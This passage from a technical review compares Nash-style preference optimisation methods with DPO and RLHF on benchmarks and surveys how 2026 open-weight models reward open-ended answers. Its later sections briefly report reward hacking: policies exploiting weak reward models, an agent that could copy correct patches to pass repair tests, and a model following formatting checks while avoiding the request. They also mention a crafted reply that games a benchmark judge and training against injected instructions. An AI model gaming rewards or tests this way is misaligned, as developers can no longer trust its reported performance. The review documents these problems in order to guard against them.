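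The last row is the strongest result in the table. The policy trained only to beat the starting model did so less often than any of the other policies, including the RLHF policy (99.0%). Comparisons with a weak opponent, like those with a weak anchor, probably soon stop distinguishing good answers from excellent ones, and the KL penalty then outweighs the remaining gain. This supports updating the opponent during training, even for a developer who has no interest in equilibria.

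Munos and colleagues warn that a fair comparison with RLHF is difficult, because the Nash approach relies on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model. If the preference model is more accurate, the Nash policy may win for that reason alone. They suggest that their untuned settings may also explain why some results differ from those of a related study that tuned each method separately.

### Nash methods against iterative DPO

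Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison for a Nash method because it also trains on fresh answers. Zhang and colleagues, who developed INPO, ran this comparison, starting all the methods from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training lasted three rounds, each with new prompts. The preferences came from either a scalar reward model or a pairwise preference model.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Arena-Hard makes the same comparison on 500 technical questions but does not control for length.

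| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO with a pairwise model beat iterative DPO with a reward model by 14.3 points on AlpacaEval. As the table shows, replacing DPO with INPO while keeping the reward model added 9.3 points, about two-thirds of that lead. The reward model in that run gave each answer a single score, so the preferences contained no cycles for INPO to handle.

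Switching INPO to the pairwise model added the other 5.0 points. That gain could reflect preferences that no single score can express, such as cycles, but the pairwise model was also more accurate on a standard test of reward models. For iterative DPO, the same switch added only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval but 5.4 on Arena-Hard, a difference that is hard to explain by cycles alone.

INPO's loss may be better for ordinary reasons, such as its finite target for the gap between two answers or the term that keeps the model close to the original. Removing that term lowered the score by 1.0 point with the pairwise model and 2.2 points with the reward model, so most of the lead must come from elsewhere. In practice, INPO also trained on the best and worst of eight answers, although its theory assumes two independent samples.

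INPO's lead was smaller when training began from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences. On AlpacaEval, where a judge evaluates the answers, iterative DPO scored 35.4%, SPPO 39.2% and INPO 41.8%. The choice of method had almost no effect on six academic benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge and math word problems. The three methods averaged between 57.2% and 57.9%, and the starting model scored 57.8%.

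Wu and colleagues compared their multiplayer method, MNPO, with several others on Gemma-2-9B-it, another model that its developer had already tuned. A reward model supplied the preferences, and GPT-5-mini was the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
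| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

INPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval was 1.7 points here, compared with 14.1 when Zhang and colleagues used the pairwise model for both. MNPO's lead over INPO was smaller still. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the order of the last three methods on AlpacaEval could easily be chance. The gap on Arena-Hard is larger, but SPPO scored below the starting model there, which is strange for a method that beat DPO on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues also report that only MNPO scored above zero on the AIME 2024 math competition, with 3.3%, or one problem out of 30.

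### Holding more things fixed

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* contains a more careful comparison of INPO, DENPO (the paper's own method) and XPO, a version of online DPO with an added term that encourages the policy to explore unfamiliar answers. Nan and colleagues gave all three the same starting model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), the same 20,000 prompts per round and the same reward model. They trained each configuration three times and scored it with the same judges.

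| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, steps eight times larger | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

INPO beat XPO by 5 to 7 points, and the variation between runs is too small to explain this. It also needed half as many generated answers and less computing time (about 7 GPU-hours per round, against about 13). This is the best evidence in the group that a Nash-style update can outperform a DPO-style one. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because half of XPO's samples come from the starting model and there was no plain iterative DPO run. Nan and colleagues also tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but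 report only one setting for XPO. The reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, so the result shows that INPO optimises an ordinary score well.

DENPO had no advantage over INPO at the default step size. It led only with larger steps, which made INPO unstable, and the size of the lead depended on the judge. The best version of DENPO led the best version of INPO by 4.6 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 2.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo.

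DENPO trains two policies, so Nan and colleagues also compared the methods at nearly equal computing time. They continued one INPO run for six rounds, which took 45.9 GPU-hours, while three rounds of DENPO took 47.9. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as judge, DENPO's final score was 57.9%. INPO peaked at 54.0% and then fell to 45.6% by the end of training. The fairer comparison uses INPO's peak, because a developer would sensibly have stopped there. On that basis, DENPO led by about 4 points, with a single run of each method. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the lead was about 1 point, and on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the two tied.

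Equal compute is hard to define when a method peaks early, because training it for the whole budget puts it at a disadvantage, while stopping it early leaves the budgets unequal. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each method's best checkpoint within a fixed budget, provided that they choose the checkpoints using data separate from the final test.

### Does a preference model that allows cycles produce a better policy?

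Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the same training algorithm, SPPO, and changing only the preference model. All the preference models started from the same small language model, Gemma-2B-it. After three rounds, the policy trained with Bradley–Terry scores won 40.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the policy trained with the General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences, won 42.1%. With only 500 questions, chance could easily explain the 1.2-point difference.

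Their full method reached 46.8%, but it changed the algorithm as well as the preference model. It uses the hybrid model described earlier, which adds an ordinary score to a cyclic term, and varies the weights of the two parts from round to round:

weight of the ordinary score = 1 + λ/√t, weight of the cyclic term = 1 − λ/√t

where t is the number of the round. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. In the first round, this doubles the ordinary score and removes the cyclic term completely. By the third round, the ordinary score still has 1.58 times its normal weight and the cyclic term only 0.42 times. On AlpacaEval, the schedule raised the win rate from 43.0% to 44.75% compared with using the hybrid model at constant weights.

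They present the schedule as a curriculum that teaches general quality before finer distinctions, which may be right. But their best policy came from training that gave cycles less than half of their estimated weight throughout, which only weakly supports the view that cycles were what the earlier methods lacked. A natural control would be to apply the same growing and shrinking weights to a Bradley–Terry model, since a larger weight on the score also sharpens the preferences and so strengthens each update.

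### Rebuilding Direct Nash Optimization

DNO's original results came from one base model and a proprietary judge. Tsai and colleagues tested their rebuilt version on two others, with GPT-4o rating the model's answers alongside its own. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
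|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

By this measure, the procedure also worked on an older model, Mistral 7B Instruct, which rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each three-round run took about 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors and used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

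The 8-billion-parameter model's finish above the 70-billion-parameter version is weak evidence for DNO. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, which doesn't involve a game, had already raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model above the 70-billion-parameter version on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. DNO's lead over DPO on a fixed dataset was also inconsistent. Against an older GPT-4 model, DPO scored 66.4%, better than the first two rounds of DNO (61.4% and 64.9%) but worse than the third (70.2%).

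Next they removed parts of the procedure, in a separate set of runs:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
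| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowered the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points. The last version started from a different checkpoint, and it scored nearly 10 points lower than a run that started from that same checkpoint. The third and fourth rows suggest that the model learns something useful from cases where its own answer beats the teacher's.

However, three of the four changes moved the plain win rate by less than a point. The length adjustment is meant to reduce the advantage of long answers, but here it raised the score of the full version, which gave the longest answers, and lowered all the others. One possible reason is that a minority of the full version's answers were extremely long and lost, and the adjustment credited that version with the wins it would have had at a normal length. Tsai and colleagues say that they have not validated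 the adjustment for answers this long. Until someone does, the ablations are weak evidence about which parts of DNO matter.

Each result also comes from a single run. Two runs of the full procedure scored 45.3% and 43.9%. Another run, with the same minimum gap between ratings but separate scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.7%. The score difference between these implementations is as large as the effect of removing GPT-4o's answers.

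### When the teacher is also the judge

In the main DNO experiment, GPT-4o wrote one of the six candidate answers, rated all six, supplied the opponent's answers on the benchmark and judged the result. It preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on 388 prompts and its own on 416, with one tie. It is more likely that the smaller model had learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly than that it had become as good as GPT-4o.

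Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measures how much judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The favouritism score averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the data, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be used to correct the results here.

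Changing the rater while keeping GPT-4o as the final judge gives some idea of the effect. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the small model reached 40.1%, keeping 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o as the rater. Against the older GPT-4 model, it kept only 45%. The lost gain could reflect favouritism or GPT-4o's more accurate ratings. Mistral 7B kept 82% of its gain when a larger Mistral model was the rater.

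A strong teacher creates a second problem, because improvements that researchers credit to preference training may come from imitating the teacher. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from AI feedback appeared to help mostly because the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples was weaker than the model that judged the answers. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than fine-tuning on the weaker model's examples and then applying reinforcement learning. Tsai and colleagues did not fine-tune their model directly on GPT-4o's answers, so this simpler method might have done as well as DNO.

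The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Nan and colleagues avoid the overlap between teacher and judge. Open-weight reward or preference models supplied the training preferences. GPT models judged the benchmarks and wrote the answers that the trained models were compared against, but they did not write or rate the answers used in training. These results are therefore more convincing than DNO's, even though the absolute win rates are similar.

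### How far tuning and judges can move a score

Small changes in settings can matter more than the choice of method. In the experiments by Nan and colleagues, the settings that made INPO unstable lowered its AlpacaEval score from 53.7% to 30.2%. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method, and the win rate against the older GPT-4 model changed by 5 to 10 points.

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO, but ran iterative DPO and SPPO from their published code. This is normal practice, but it favours the new method. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO and online DPO with little tuning, both scored slightly below the starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about either method from these results, and the results don't justify one. SPPO raised a similar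 model's score by 14 points when Zhang and colleagues ran it.

The results also depend on the judge. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave GPT-5 a win rate of 41.4% on Arena-Hard, below the 45.0% it gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. On AlpacaEval, the same Gemma model scored 50.2% and Llama 3.3 70B only 29.4%. MNPO's win over GPT-5, which Wu and colleagues call surprising and count in their method's favour, is better evidence that the test, as they ran it, doesn't measure general quality. Differences of a few points between training methods on that test may reflect the judge's stylistic preferences.

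Answers with no content can also score well on a benchmark. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which a fake model that gave the same specially crafted reply to every prompt had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. None of the trained models discussed here did anything so crude. But exploits learned from one judge can work on another, as they did on GPT-4.1, and a method that optimises harder may produce more of them.

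## What do published training recipes use?

Developers of recent open-weight models rely mainly on reinforcement learning instead of DPO, which was common in 2023 and 2024. They use a different reward for each kind of task. Programs check answers that are clearly right or wrong, and language models judge most of the others, either by scoring each answer or by comparing two.

### Specialists merged into one model

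NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters, is a good example of where preferences now fit in. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its developers trained it in four main stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on example answers.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, sending each answer to a program or reward model suited to the task.
3. They trained copies of the model as specialists in areas such as reasoning, vision and software agents. One copy, the alignment teacher, learned mainly from preferences.
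4. They merged the specialists into a single student by distillation.

In distillation, the student writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of prompt assigns a probability to each token. If the specialist gives a token 40% and the student gives it 20%, the update raises the token's probability in proportion to log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. The alignment teacher supplied the probabilities for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which was partly meant to improve chat. These shares are only a rough guide to how much preferences shaped the final model.

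*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models, unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the developers trained separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then combined the experts' parameters directly. None of the five specialises in open-ended conversation. The instruction-following expert may have learned partly from preferences, which outsiders can check because the developers released their data and code.

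DeepSeek's developers went further with distillation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they describe training more than ten specialists, using GRPO for the reinforcement learning, and merging them with the objective

minimise: Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its weight. If the weights add up to 1 and several specialists count on the same prompt, the best student is a geometric mixture of them, the same kind of blend that Nash-MD uses as an opponent. Suppose an alignment specialist gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while another specialist gives each half the time. With equal weights, the ideal student gives A 75% of the time. DeepSeek's developers intend the most relevant specialist to dominate on each prompt, which would reduce this dilution. Even so, results about the optimal policy in RLHF or a preference game apply to the specialist, and the released model only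 approximates it.

### How developers judge open-ended answers

For Nemotron 3.5 Super's alignment teacher, a generative reward model compared every answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. The reward was the average of the scores on several criteria. Its predecessor's developers had instead compared the policy's answers with each other "in a cyclical format", which probably means that each answer met the next one in a loop. ("Cyclical" here describes the schedule, not the preferences.)

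NVIDIA's developers give no reason for the change. A likely benefit is fairer rewards within the group, because an anchor gives every answer the same opponent. In a loop, a mediocre answer between two poor ones can get a higher reward than a good answer between two excellent ones. The aim was probably not to save judge calls, since a loop of 16 answers needs 16 comparisons, as many as an anchor does.

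StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also used an anchor for tasks without checkable answers. It converted the judge's score into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which limits the reward for beating the anchor by a wide margin. Raising an answer's lead over the anchor from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to its win rate, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. A second model lowered the judge's training reward when the judge picked the right answer for bad reasons.

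NVIDIA's developers put more effort into the judge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in reward models, especially in smaller reward models. The developers therefore built a new judge from the Ultra model. It can follow written principles, so after each round of training they could target a weakness by changing the principles instead of retraining the judge. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA team used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge and compared every pair of answers to each prompt to get a high-quality signal. Some of the training prompts came from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and from votes in Chatbot Arena.

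Other developers rely more on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. DeepSeek's developers dropped scalar reward models for DeepSeek-V4 because training them requires extensive human labelling. Instead, the policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers say this works better with only a small, varied set of human labels, but they give no comparison to support the claim. Using one model for both roles also carries the risk that it will miss the same flaws when judging as it does when answering.

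Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot AI uses several rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. The description does not specify whether the judge sees one answer or two. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which presents a family of models for agent tasks, reduces rubric judgements to 0 or 1. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models because each has different weaknesses. It also uses human-written answers, which it calls "anchors", as examples of natural style and apparently not as opponents.

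| Model | Date | Reward for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | November 2026 | Comparison with an anchor |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Comparison with an anchor, averaged over criteria |
| AgentOmnia | July 2026 | Rubrics, each judgement 0 or 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Rubric-guided judgement by the policy itself |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Comparisons among the policy's own answers |
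| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Comparison of every pair in the group |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Generative reward models with several rubrics |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | Comparison with an anchor, converted to a win rate |

### Why DPO lost ground

Lambert lists Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, as the model that started the DPO period. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B followed. DPO appealed to developers mainly because its simplicity let them try new data quickly. Lambert argues that the data and starting model matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

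In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 report drew attention to reinforcement learning without a neural reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, says that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using GRPO with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that the policy could exploit it in large-scale training. They also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps, partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct.

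Rules alone are not enough to reward good advice. In July 2025, Moonshot AI released *Kimi K2* (2025), which combined checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended answers. This was an early example of using quality judgements and checkable rewards in the same reinforcement-learning stage, which is now common. Kimi K2.5 extended such judgements to coding and search agents, and the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning across several domains.

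Lambert predicted that reasoning models would bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences too. That seems to explain the change better than performance alone, since DPO sometimes trailed by only a point or two in controlled comparisons. Once developers have built a system that samples and scores answers to math problems, adding a judge for open-ended prompts takes much less work than building the whole system for preferences.

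### What is left to preferences

Developers score outputs with a program wherever they can specify success. In one of the environments for Nemotron 3.5 Super, code earned a reward of 1 if it received full credit on an Olympiad-level problem and 0 otherwise. For math and science, a language model often checks whether the final answer matches a known one. Some safety training also uses a program, as when Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and a program checked whether the agent had made the tool call that the attacker wanted.

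Developers use preferences and rubrics for the remaining qualities, including tone, relevance, writing quality and the right amount of detail. GLM-5's developers also include "emotional intelligence".

Judges also help when a checkable reward captures only part of the task. Reflection AI found that Beam learned to follow the format while avoiding the request when a program checked formatting instructions. It therefore required answers to pass both the program's check and a judge's assessment of whether they addressed the request. NVIDIA similarly mixed preference training into the training of Ultra's specialist in instruction following and factuality to keep it from overfitting to its tests.

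Models can exploit checkable rewards too. When NVIDIA trained Ultra to repair software, it deleted later versions of the code from each test environment and blocked downloads, because the agent could otherwise have copied the correct patch. A program that checks the result is safer than a judge only if the agent can't get that result by cheating.

### Memory, judge calls and debugging

The methods differ in how many models developers must run during training:

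| Method | Models needed | New answers | Judge or reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Policy, with reference probabilities computed in advance | No | None |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model and a network that estimates expected reward | Yes | One per answer |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference and reward model | Yes | One per answer |
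| GRPO with a pairwise judge | Policy, reference and judge | Yes | One per answer with an anchor, more for every pair |
| Nash-MD | Policy, reference and preference model | Yes, from both the policy and the blend | One per pair |

The judge can be the largest of these models. A Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek's developers use the policy as the judge, so they don't need a separate one. Kimi K2.5's objective also removes the need for a separate reference model. It penalises movement away from the policy that wrote the answers, and developers can record that policy's probabilities as it writes. However, as with SPPO, many small steps can still take the model far from where it started.

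Generating judgements takes time as well as memory. In the general reinforcement-learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, each batch held 8,192 answers, 16 to a prompt. If every prompt had been open-ended, comparing each answer with an anchor would have required 8,192 comparisons per batch, and comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt would have required 61,440. AgentOmnia's developers describe generative rewards as a main bottleneck in training. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which presents a training library, attributes delays to swapping models in and out of memory and to waiting for a few unusually slow judgements while other processors sit idle. NVIDIA's developers reduced the delay for Nemotron 3.5 Super by penalising long reasoning when they trained the judge.

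DPO is the easiest to debug, because two runs can use exactly the same answers and labels. In reinforcement learning, a bad result can come from the judge, the prompts, the sampling or the update. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, responses grew rapidly during preference training. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, and the judge was given only the final answer, so a judge rewarding length could not directly explain it. The developers added a bonus for shorter responses, adjusted to average zero within each group. They gave a further bonus for concision only to high-quality answers, so that the policy could not raise its reward with short, poor ones.

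### Does any released model use a Nash solver?

None of these recipes names Nash-MD, INPO or any other algorithm designed to find a Nash equilibrium. Lambert mentions DNO only as one of many variants of DPO, not as the method used to train a released model.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 comes closest, because it compares every pair of the policy's own answers, which resembles self-play. But for each pair, NVIDIA's judge gives both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 as well as a ranking from 1 to 6, while the preference game counts only how often an answer wins. NVIDIA also adjusts the reward for length. As with other uses of self-play in GRPO, the theory guarantees little about the final policy when preferences are cyclic.

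Step 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Beam resemble the Nash game less closely, because their anchors are fixed opponents. The reasons developers give for all these recipes concern reward hacking, labelling costs and training speed, not cyclic preferences.

These recipes don't prove that no released model has used a Nash solver, because they cover only some open-weight developers and don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their current closed models.
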